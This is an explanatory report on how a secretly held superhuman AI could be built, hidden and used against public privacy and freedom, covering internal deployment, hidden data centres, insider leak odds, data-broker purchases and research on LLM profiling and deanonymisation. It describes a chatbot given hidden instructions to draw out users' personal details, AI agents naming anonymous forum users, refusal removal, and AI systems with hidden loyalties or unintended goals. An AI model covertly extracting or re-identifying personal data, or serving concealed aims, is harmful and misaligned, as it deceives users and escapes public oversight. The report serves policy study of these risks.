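# Secret superhuman AI and the loss of public freedom and privacy

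## What is the worry, and what would count as a case of it?

The worry about secret superhuman AI is that a government or company could build an AI far more capable than any the public knows of, keep it hidden, and use it in ways that erode people's privacy and civil liberties. Nobody has produced public evidence that such a system exists. People study the idea anyway because the few organisations that build the most capable AI models use them before outsiders see them.

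A case of this scenario must have three parts: somebody has a capability that nobody outside can match, conceals the system or what they do with it, and uses it against the public. Each part is fairly ordinary on its own. Companies keep trade secrets, spy agencies keep almost everything secret, and a laboratory that is ahead of its rivals may use its lead to design drugs. People who know about a system can argue about it, vote on it or sue over it, and even those who don't know might notice something odd and protect themselves if their tools are as good as the other side's. When all three parts are present, the public has neither the knowledge nor the tools, and little protects it except the restraint of whoever is in charge.

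In this report, "the project" means the organisation, public or private, that builds and runs the system. "The holder" means the people who decide how to use the system. They may be a very small part of the project, such as five people in a company of thousands.

Privacy here means people's control over who learns what about them, including what others infer about them. A woman who has told nobody about an illness loses privacy when a machine works it out from her shopping. Public freedom means the liberties people use in dealing with power, such as speaking, publishing, protesting, organising, voting and taking the government to court. Interference destroys this freedom. On one long-standing view, domination destroys it too, where domination means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, whether or not it does. It would count as a case if the AI's holder practised mass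 surveillance, which means collecting or analysing information about a whole population rather than named suspects. It would also count if the holder watched only a few dozen reporters and organisers.

### How developers build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and has it guess each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). After every batch of guesses, a program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the guesses better. To keep improving, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Later stages adjust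 the weights in the same way for other purposes. The developer sets problems with checkable answers and reinforces the attempts that succeed. It also trains the model to behave in a certain way, which usually includes refusing instructions of a kind that the developer regards as harmful.

All of this consumes compute, the chips and running time that AI systems need. Running the finished model costs far less than training it. An operator loads the weights onto chips, sends in a request and gets the answer back piece by piece. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and that a single query costs a few cents. Whoever has the weights and enough chips can therefore run many copies at once.

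They can also remove the model's refusals with more training, and developers already experiment with "helpful-only" versions that comply with every request. They may also be able to change the model's behaviour without training, by editing the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that most chat models process before each request. Stix and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

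Internal deployment, the use of an AI system only inside the organisation that developed it, is routine. OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues distinguish systems open to the whole company from those open only to selected teams or to the leadership. The narrowest arrangement they list gives access only to the chief executive. They concede that outsiders know very little about what companies do, so their list describes possibilities.

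### How close the known models come

Superhuman AI is an AI system that does better than the best human experts at most intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from AI Futures Project, sets a stricter test for AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets a less demanding one. It considers systems that surpass top experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as cyber offence and strategic planning. The labels also have commercial and legal stakes. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats AGI as a contested term and notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, increasingly prefers to talk about superintelligence instead. A company's announcement that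 it has or hasn't reached one of these milestones is therefore weak evidence compared with a list of what its systems can do.

The strongest publicly known models of October 2026 still fall short of the definition used here. They match or beat specialists on many clearly stated tasks with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and programming. On long, open-ended work, they still rely on people to choose the problem and catch the errors. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and people in the field disagree about how much of that has happened. Public models also give only a lower bound on the capabilities that exist. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that three to nine months typically pass between the moment a frontier capability first exists and its announcement. If that is roughly right,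 the best system at any given time is probably one the public hasn't seen.

Some of the harm could also come before AI is superhuman in every field. A system that was better than any analyst at connecting scraps of personal data, and better than any programmer at breaking into phones, could do a lot of damage to privacy even if it were mediocre at physics.

### Where the idea comes from

The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the government moved once most scientists believed a bomb was near, and that a similar consensus will form around AGI. A commission that advises the US Congress on China has formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) takes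 up that call. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper quoted in Outlook Business, opposes the plan and predicts that rivals would act against such a project rather than put up with a lasting imbalance.

The Manhattan Project worked hard to stay hidden from Congress, Kokotajlo notes, partly for fear that Congress would cut its funding, and it failed to stay hidden from the Soviet Union. The worry about Congress continued after the bomb itself was no longer secret. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes the thinking behind the Smyth Report, the official account that the government released: General Leslie Groves, the project's director, feared that uncontrolled leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress". AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* predicts that foreign powers would probably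 discover a secret AI project too. A system would still count as secret here if a rival's spies knew all about it but the holder's own legislature had never heard of it, because the concealment that matters for privacy and freedom is from the public and the bodies that act for it, meaning legislatures, courts and the press.

A holder may also cite rivals as a reason to hurry. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later came to think that the project had lacked caution because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. A holder who says there is no time for outside scrutiny may be sincere but mistaken.

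In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered secret and half-secret AI projects. In a passage reproduced in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023), he expected intelligence agencies to begin watching researchers once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence was close. He thought governments could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress. He also thought AI research was hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer, which is less true now that frontier training fills whole data centres with chips. Carrigan finds the passage politically naive because Bostrom assumed that technology firms weren't already bound up with the national security state. If Carrigan is right, government and corporate projects were never clearly separate.

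*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) distinguishes the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good. Secret superhuman AI is mostly a version of the political problem: the system works as intended, but the intention is bad, or at least answerable to nobody. Bostrom also separated openness about code from openness about capabilities, since a developer can tell society what its systems can do without giving others the means to copy them. He was ambivalent about the effects of openness about capabilities, because a government that can see exactly how far a project has progressed also knows when to take it over. He discussed surveillance only briefly, mentioning that AI might invade people's privacy or help oppressive regimes target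 dissidents, but also that better surveillance might suppress crime and terrorism. He judged that faster AI progress would probably be beneficial on balance in the short and medium term.

Three texts published in April 2025 linked secrecy to power. In one, Stix and colleagues argued that a company could make large advances internally without outsiders noticing. In another, Forethought named three risk factors for a coup: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties inside AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Forethought's argument answers an old objection to comparing AI with the atomic bomb. In *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace (2014) allowed that the United States might have dominated the world with the bomb, but thought that any small group inside the project would have found it hard. Small groups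 have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers who might refuse to help, but Forethought claims that sufficiently advanced AI removes that need.

Kokotajlo writes the most directly about secrecy. He expects companies to hide AGI for some months by default because they fear public backlash, competitors and being slowed down. During that time, only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the system is trustworthy. He once thought openness was dangerous because it would speed up the AI race. By 2025 he had concluded that the race was happening anyway, and he now wants companies to report publicly what their internal AI systems can do.

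All three texts are chiefly about catastrophes on the scale of a coup or a runaway machine, and mention privacy only in passing. But Kokotajlo adds that the people in charge could also do "various less extreme things" with their power and would be tempted to. In his mundane examples, the security team wants to know which employees might be leaking, and the communications team wants to win its war against the company's critics. Much of the loss of privacy and freedom this report considers would come from similarly mundane temptations.

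### Two invented cases

In Case A, a contractor used government computers to train a model for an intelligence agency in a democracy. The agency has since trained the model further on intercepted messages. It also feeds the system commercial data, which is personal information that companies sell, such as phone locations. About two hundred people, including the head of government, have clearance to know that the system exists. The legislature's intelligence committee has heard about "improved analytical tools" and has asked nothing further. The agency first used the system against terrorism and still does, but the system now also ranks the likely sources of newspaper stories and predicts which protest groups will grow. Officials act on the results in ways that look like routine or bad luck, such as a tax audit or a permit that never arrives.

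In case B, a company sells a good model to hundreds of millions of people and keeps a much better one secret. Only the chief executive, four colleagues and a small engineering team can use it, and none of them wants to overthrow a government. Other employees assume that the next release is running late. The executives ask the secret model for research ideas and business strategy. They also have it search data brokers' records and customers' conversations with the public model for people who might obstruct the company. It finds a regulator with debts and an engineer who is about to talk to a reporter.

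The agency has legal powers and official secrecy, but oversight bodies are supposed to question it. The company can't compel anyone to hand over data, but it needs fewer people to agree, and ordinary commercial confidentiality covers most of what it does. The two could also merge. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a secret company project to bring in the White House, because a president who already knows about the project will treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

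### What falls outside

A government that openly puts cameras on every corner may damage freedom more than the agency in case A. But this is a different problem, because people who know about the cameras can change their behaviour, document abuses or leave. If the government also secretly runs a system that works out far more than the cameras appear to show, that system falls within the scenario.

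The worry also excludes an open seizure of power. The danger in Forethought's report ends with somebody visibly taking over a state. Loyal AI systems that spy on opponents are a step toward that takeover, so case A could turn out to be the early stage of a coup. But it need not go any further, because a holder who quietly gets what they want has little reason to abolish elections.

Of the related dangers, an AI system's escape from control is the hardest to separate from this one. Stix and colleagues distinguish loss of control, in which the AI system itself is the threat, from the accumulation of power by the people who use it. Cases A and B are of the second kind. Kokotajlo doubts that the two would stay separate. He thinks a secret project would most likely produce a system whose goals differ from what its makers intended, run by people who believe it has the intended goals. In his view,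 the executives in case B only think they are the holder. This is a forecast about systems nobody has built, and he says he isn't confident in it. If he is right, secret superhuman AI is an unstable condition that first harms privacy and freedom and then ends in something worse.

A security agency that secretly ran a popular commercial model over a whole country's phone records would meet two of the three parts of the definition, because the use is secret and it falls on the public. It would not meet the first part, unmatched capability, as long as it had the same model as everyone else. Reporters, courts and rival firms can test that model, learn roughly what an agency could get out of it, and use it themselves. Nobody else has the phone records, and that matters to the harm. But if exclusive data counted as unmatched capability, every intelligence agency with a private archive would be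 a case of secret superhuman AI.

So the example is not quite a full case. It would become one if the agency obtained the weights, trained the model to stop refusing requests, and kept training it on data the agency had intercepted until it surpassed human experts and could do things the public version can't. Even if the original were a famous product, the public wouldn't know what the altered copy could do.

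## Could a superhuman AI be completed without the public knowing?

A superhuman AI could probably be completed without the public knowing, most likely in a data centre that everybody knows about. A project can try to hide the existence of its data centre, the capability of its model, or how it uses the model. Hiding a large data centre is hard, but a company that already runs well-known ones has no need to, because the buildings look the same from outside whether the model in them is ordinary or superhuman. Hiding how the model is used is even easier than hiding its capability. The same chips that answer customers' questions can also rank a newspaper's likely confidential sources, and only the people who gave the instructions and whoever reads the logs would know.

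### Why a project would hide its progress

The obvious commercial motive for secrecy is fear of rivals. Competitors can use any model that is sold publicly, and Stix and colleagues expect companies to hold back their best systems if they come to believe that the first to build AGI will take the whole market. Companies also worry about theft. News of an extraordinary system gives foreign intelligence services and criminals a reason to steal its weights, and tighter security usually means that fewer employees know what the company has. Public backlash is another fear, and Kokotajlo expects the leaders of such a project to have enemies at home and abroad from whom they will want to hide it.

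A company that expects the government to nationalise it or shut it down has a reason to hide its progress from officials. If the company has already told the president, the government has its own reasons to keep the project quiet, since large military projects are secret by default. Kokotajlo thinks the White House would then hesitate to consult many outside scientists, because any of them might leak the secret.

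Companies also have financial reasons not to keep their AI secret. Frontier data centres cost billions, and a company can't sell subscriptions to a product nobody has heard of. Famous products also help it recruit staff and impress investors. The company in case B avoids this problem by selling a good model and keeping a better one to itself. Stix and colleagues argue that sales could become minor compared with the gains from using the best model for AI research, where it might let a staff of hundreds do the work of tens of millions, though that number is speculative. The company Safe Superintelligence has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that every model it builds before then will stay in-house. A government project doesn't need customers, though it does need a budget.

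Kokotajlo concedes that an AI would be difficult to conceal if it had to learn from millions of live conversations with customers. He doesn't expect AGI to need that, at least if it arrives in the next few years, and he says he would be glad to be wrong.

Kokotajlo expects the Chinese Communist Party to find out about an American project whether or not the American public does, just as, he claims, Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. If that pattern holds, secrecy would keep the project hidden from voters but not from the foreign rival used to justify it. Successful espionage would not necessarily make the project public, because a spy service that has infiltrated a project usually wants to protect its source and so has little reason to tell the press.

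### How long companies keep models to themselves now

Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months between a capability's first appearance and its announcement roughly fits the few cases with known dates. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that November. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice, in late 2022 and made it public more than a year later, in early 2024. A company can have good reasons for keeping a model in-house, and Stix and colleagues commend the Voice Engine delay as caution.

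The public eventually heard about all of these models. Nobody can measure the gap for a model its developer never mentions, so the known cases probably make the typical gap look shorter than it is.

Developers can also announce what a model can do well before they release it. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. Outsiders can check the proofs to learn something about the model's mathematical ability, but they can't test the model on anything else. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May. In both cases, the earliest known date is when the developer chose to show something to outsiders. The capability had existed for some time before that,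 and the public would need to know how long.

### Getting ahead on the same chips

A few months of silence matter more if the project moves faster than everyone else during them. Stix and colleagues work through an example about algorithmic efficiency, which is a measure of how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. They start from an estimate that efficiency improves threefold every year, so that a training run that needs 900 chips this year would need 300 next year. If E₀ is today's efficiency and k is the yearly factor, efficiency after t years is

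E(t) = E₀ × k^t

With k = 3, efficiency triples in a year. If a company's internal model does so much of the research that k rises to 9, the company makes the same progress in six months, because solving 9^t = 3 gives t = ½.

The company's ninefold gain in a year is described as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the rate, because two ordinary years of threefold gains also multiply to nine. Tripling the rate would mean a 27-fold gain each year, or an ordinary year's progress every four months.

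Faster progress would increase how much a company could hide during the gap Kokotajlo describes. A company that keeps quiet for nine months at the ordinary pace hides an improvement of about 2.3 times. At the faster pace it hides an improvement of about 5.2 times, which competitors working at the ordinary pace would need eighteen months to match. The company could keep releasing public models on the usual schedule, and nobody who judged it by those models would notice a change.

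In this example, the company doesn't need to buy any more chips. Stix and colleagues conclude that people who watch for construction and hardware purchases might get no warning. But the example is hypothetical, and it assumes that a model can keep speeding up research on the same hardware, even though testing research ideas also requires chips.

The number of chips needed to develop a superhuman AI is disputed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an investigation of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had arrived at around half of these innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip and the usual unit for counting AI hardware.) Nobody could find every set of eight such chips in the world. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several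 of the most important innovations give different benefits at different scales, so checking them takes a lot of compute. Scher thinks nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

The need for large experiments, though, does little to prevent an established company from working in secret. It already has the chips, and it can move some of them from serving customers to running experiments without changing anything a satellite could photograph. Its progress might be slower than in the example, but no more visible. Secrecy is much harder for a newcomer without a known data centre, because it has to acquire the chips for its large experiments and find somewhere to put them.

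Close competition could also shorten a secret lead. If three companies automate their research in the same year, none of them has a capability that nobody else can match, even if the public doesn't know about any of them. One of them might then announce its system, which would lead people to suspect that the others have something similar. This is a reason to doubt that a secret lead would last, but only if the rivals stay close. In the arithmetic above, a rival that doesn't automate its research falls further behind every month.

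### What chips, power and satellite images reveal

A project that hides its data centre as well must first obtain GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and very few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, describes a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today, so a hidden project needs chips that another company made and sold.

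Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips might be missing using data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips, or about 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

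That gives a very generous ceiling on the largest hidden cluster, because it assumes that a single project holds every missing chip, and the chips almost certainly aren't all in one place. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, so a million H100s would draw about a gigawatt. For comparison, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* gives 691 megawatts for Prometheus, a vast data centre that Meta is building in Ohio and that anyone can look up on a map.

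The size of the site gives a tighter limit. A data centre turns all its electricity into heat, and large sites need large outdoor cooling equipment to remove it. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few buildings of that size have cooling towers, so one with a row of them stands out. Smaller sites use the same kind of equipment found on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement for each size, with power draw calculated at about a kilowatt per chip.

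| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | How easily a searcher could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive outward feature |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Looks much like an ordinary commercial building |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, unless the owner hides it deliberately |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal, though they can't exclude it |

The 10-megawatt threshold rests on thin evidence from one computer program that sorted satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below, but the sample included only four of these smaller centres. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that deliberate concealment needs more study. Intelligence agencies may have better detection methods than any that have been published.

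A project with a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could train a serious model. An H100 performs at most roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a big training run might get 40% of that. Over a hundred days, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, and 100,000 would perform ten times as many. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed treaties that would ban training runs above a certain size, with limits of 10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27 operations. A hidden cluster anywhere in this range could exceed the two lower limits but would fall short of the other two. However, Prometheus alone has about seven times the power of the largest site in the table, so a project that stayed entirely out of sight would have to make up the difference with better methods.

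A secret project could also start from weights that someone else had already paid to train. A security agency that obtained the weights of a commercial model could train it further and run a great many copies at a site of modest size. This is probably the most plausible way a wholly hidden site could matter.

Photographs of a known site give only limited evidence of the AI being developed there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two large data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, with what their owners had announced, and finds that the announcements didn't always match the activity on the ground. The images are therefore a useful check on companies' claims, but they can't show the chips inside a building. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans,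 and it warns that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half its estimate. Power then gives a rough figure for compute, which gives only a loose idea of how good a model might be.

Even a perfect estimate would not show what the site is used for. 404 Media reports that AI companies rent computing capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, sometimes under secret arrangements. Epoch AI's map also covered only about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025, because it focuses on the largest sites. Intelligence agencies presumably see much more, but a government running a secret project is unlikely to let its own agencies expose it.

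### How many people can know

People are a likelier source of exposure than photographs. The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret, mainly to show that a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago. Suppose that N people know the secret and that each has a small probability p of giving it away in any one year, whether on purpose or by accident. The probability that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one of them doesn't is

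φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes uses φ as the yearly rate of exposure. The probability that the secret has come out after t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

To estimate p, Grimes took three real secrets and assumed that each had reached at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders and got a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave nearly the same figure. A scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI, which he assumed 500 insiders had kept secret for six years, gave about 245 in a million, roughly sixty times higher.

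Putting both values into the formula gives these probabilities of exposure within two years:

| People who know | With p = 4.09 in a million | With p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 21% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.04% | 2.4% |

For the two hundred people in case A, the figures are about 0.2% and 9%.

Three days after the formula was published, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) objected in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that it didn't work for groups whose size changes, although the results for groups of fixed size were sound. Grimes (2016) accepted in *Correction* that the original equation holds only when the rate, φ, is constant. If φ varies, its integral over time replaces tφ. Under the corrected equation, a project with 1,000 insiders in its first year and 50 in its second would have a probability of exposure between 0.4% and 20%.

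Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so the model allows at most one expected exposure a year, however many people know the secret. This limits the top right figure in the table to 86%. Grimes counted in weeks instead of years when he applied the model to the pandemic in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). With weeks, a secret shared by 30,000 insiders would almost certainly get out within two years at the higher p, but the choice of unit makes hardly any difference for fifty people.

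The value of p is a much bigger problem. Grimes could learn only from secrets that came out, and he concedes that this may make p too high. He thinks his inflated headcounts, which lower p, more than compensate, since most of the National Security Agency's 30,000 employees almost certainly knew nothing about PRISM. But p is very sensitive to the headcount. Grimes mentions that 28 FBI agents were involved in the disputed hair analysis. If only those 28 had known, p would be about 4,400 in a million, and a group of fifty would face a one-in-three chance of exposure within two years. The 0.04% in the table depends on a guess about how many people at the National Security Agency knew about PRISM.

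The probability p that an insider reveals the secret need not be the same in every project. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which says that a conspiracy is defectible if its members lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. An engineer who holds valuable shares in the company, or who would go to prison for disclosing classified material, has much to lose. Legal protection for whistleblowers reduces what they risk by talking. Employees may also have stronger reasons to talk if a project harms their neighbours than if it only keeps a commercial secret.

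Despite these doubts, the risk is roughly proportional to the number of insiders, provided the risk is small. Reducing that number from 1,000 to 50 therefore cuts the risk about twentyfold, whatever p is.

### How AI labour shrinks the circle

Until now, building a frontier model has required many people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter to frontier AI development. If AI systems take over most of their work, a small team could direct thousands of copies of a model to propose ideas, write code and run experiments. Kokotajlo compares a secret AGI project with two secret Google projects that became public in 2018: Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. He argues that an AGI project could proceed with fewer people involved.

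AI copies would be unusually easy to keep quiet. An operator can record everything a copy writes, cut it off from the internet and delete its memory when the task is done. No employer could do this to human researchers, and few could come close. A model might still refuse to take part or try to report what it saw, but the operator controls its training and its connections. AI could also make the remaining human employees less likely to leak, since the security team could use it to read all their messages in search of a potential leaker.

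An organisation can reduce the number of insiders without cutting staff. The people who maintain the cooling system or sell the public model can do their jobs without knowing how capable the internal model is, and they count towards N only if they know. Sacking a researcher doesn't reduce N, because she still knows what she saw. Grimes thought that a conspiracy that quickly got rid of its members would spread panic and disunity among the rest, making each of them more likely to talk. Sudden layoffs in a company's best research team might have a similar effect, and reporters would ask about them. The organisation would do better to move people to other work before they learned anything important.

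Scher notes that humans remain important in AI research at frontier companies, though he expects AI to do substantially more of the work within several years. A project that began today would probably need hundreds of people who understood what they were building. For a group that size, Grimes's formula gives a risk of exposure anywhere from negligible to considerable.

The formula also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, which may not be true of secret AI. Snowden had documents to support his claims. If an engineer without documents told a reporter that her employer had a system far beyond anything on sale, the public might not take notice, because AI companies' executives make the same claim in public several times a year.

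## What could its holder learn about people?

The holder of a superhuman AI could probably learn most of what people's digital records imply about them, including things they have never told anyone. Ordinary commercial models can already work out a lot about one person in a few minutes. Governments once lacked the staff to do this to everyone, because people had to read the records. A stronger system would make better guesses from the same records, and it might also break into phones to get data that isn't for sale.

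### What companies collect and sell

Phone apps and web browsers record where people go and what they look at. Data brokers buy these records in bulk and sell them to advertisers. They also sell them to police departments and federal agencies, according to KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026). Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* says the US government buys data including location, browsing history, financial transactions, social media posts and app use. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that gains over 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes the contents of messages. Lawyers dispute whether agencies may buy such data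 without a warrant, but there is no technical barrier to doing so.

The Defense Intelligence Agency says one such purchase gave it location data from around the world, in which the vendor hadn't marked the American phones. Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data* reports that the agency moved the American locations to a separate database and required approval from senior officials to search it. Officials gave that approval five times in two and a half years. The agency therefore had everyone's data but rarely used it, because of an internal rule that its leaders could change.

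Outsiders know little about how much data the government buys in total. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the intelligence agencies' data purchases in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, welcomes the report's new statistics on sensitive data but points out that other parts of the government could be buying data too.

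An AI company can also learn about people from their conversations with its chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people type their worries, drafts and medical questions into chatbots, and the companies usually require them to register for full access. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines a way around this, in which people buy credits anonymously and a go-between passes on their questions without their names. It warns that nobody can guarantee that the company won't recognise the writers anyway. The company in case B wouldn't need to work out who most of its customers are, because it already has their names.

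### Linking the records to a name

Location records sold by data brokers usually don't include the phone owner's name. But Bill Budington of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a privacy group, told KIOS that police can use tools that show where a phone is at night and during working hours. Few people share both a home and a workplace with anyone else, so comparing an address list with a staff list will often reveal the owner's name.

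Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite two older results on identifying people from a few details. Four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. The second figure is so high because an average ZIP code has roughly 10,000 residents, while there are about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date for people under 80, so most residents share their combination with no one else in their ZIP code.

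Intelligence agencies have long used software to join such records. According to Just Security, older platforms searched two datasets for a shared identifier, such as a name or telephone number, and linked the records that contained it. This fails when the records have no identifier in common or spell it differently. Government buyers now want software that can handle such mismatches. MeriTalk's *ODNI Seeks Industry Input on Economic Security Data Platform* describes a planned system that would recognise the same company under different names across government and commercial records. The plan concerns companies, but matching people is a similar problem.

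A language model can also link records by what they mean. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who posts a screenshot of a conference's email accepting her first paper, with her name blacked out. In another post she praises the food near her campus, and the platform displays her city. The city has only one university, and the conference publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and affiliations. Neither post identifies her, but a model that reads both and finds the list can work out who she is.

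Chen and colleagues built a system that starts with a person's name and affiliation and searches the web for more information about them. It assembled a profile in under ten minutes for less than $3, and more than 90% of the facts in it were correct. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the person's life the profile covered. The imagined attacker also starts from sites that list researchers, such as Google Scholar, and researchers leave more public traces than most people.

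### Inferring what nobody wrote down

Once the records are combined, a model can draw conclusions that appear in none of them. Guariglia told a congressional subcommittee (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026) that a model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their visits to its website, their reactions to its social media posts, and their phone being nearby during services.

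*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive measurement of how well language models infer personal details from what people write. The researchers took 520 Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments, and spent about 112 hours working out what they could about the writers' age, sex, income, education, occupation, relationship status, location and place of birth. Then they gave the comments to nine models. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the human answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%).

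The models relied on small clues. In an invented example from the paper, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. Such clues survive ordinary anonymisation. After Staab and colleagues ran the comments through commercial software that removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

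The researchers could not ask the Reddit users, so they treated their own judgements as the correct answers and dropped the ones they felt unsure about. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can replace a careful human reader, and the model and the reader may both be wrong about the same person. But replacing the reader is what matters for mass surveillance. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models did the work 240 times faster than people and at a hundredth of the cost. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models of 2026.

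A company that runs a chatbot can have it draw clues out of people. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with hidden instructions to find out where its users lived, how old they were and what sex they were. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal this. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated ones, but the executives in case B could try this on their customers by editing the system prompt.

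### Naming the authors of anonymous text

Re-identification means working out which real person is behind anonymous or pseudonymous data. Knowing that a writer is a 47-year-old woman in Melbourne narrows the search but doesn't identify her. Lermen and colleagues tested whether models can complete the identification.

In their first experiment, the researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and links before giving the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. For nearly all the rest, it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

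Their second method works on large numbers of people. A model first reads each person's posts and summarizes anything that might help identify them. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar summaries. A computer can then find the hundred closest candidates among tens of thousands almost instantly. A stronger model compares those candidates, picks the best match or none, and gives a confidence rating. The attacker decides how much confidence to require.

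Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they required 99% of the method's answers to be right, it correctly identified 45.1% of the people. Without the step in which a model compares candidates, it identified 4.4%. An older statistical method, adapted from one that researchers had used to identify anonymous Netflix customers by their film ratings, identified 0.1%.

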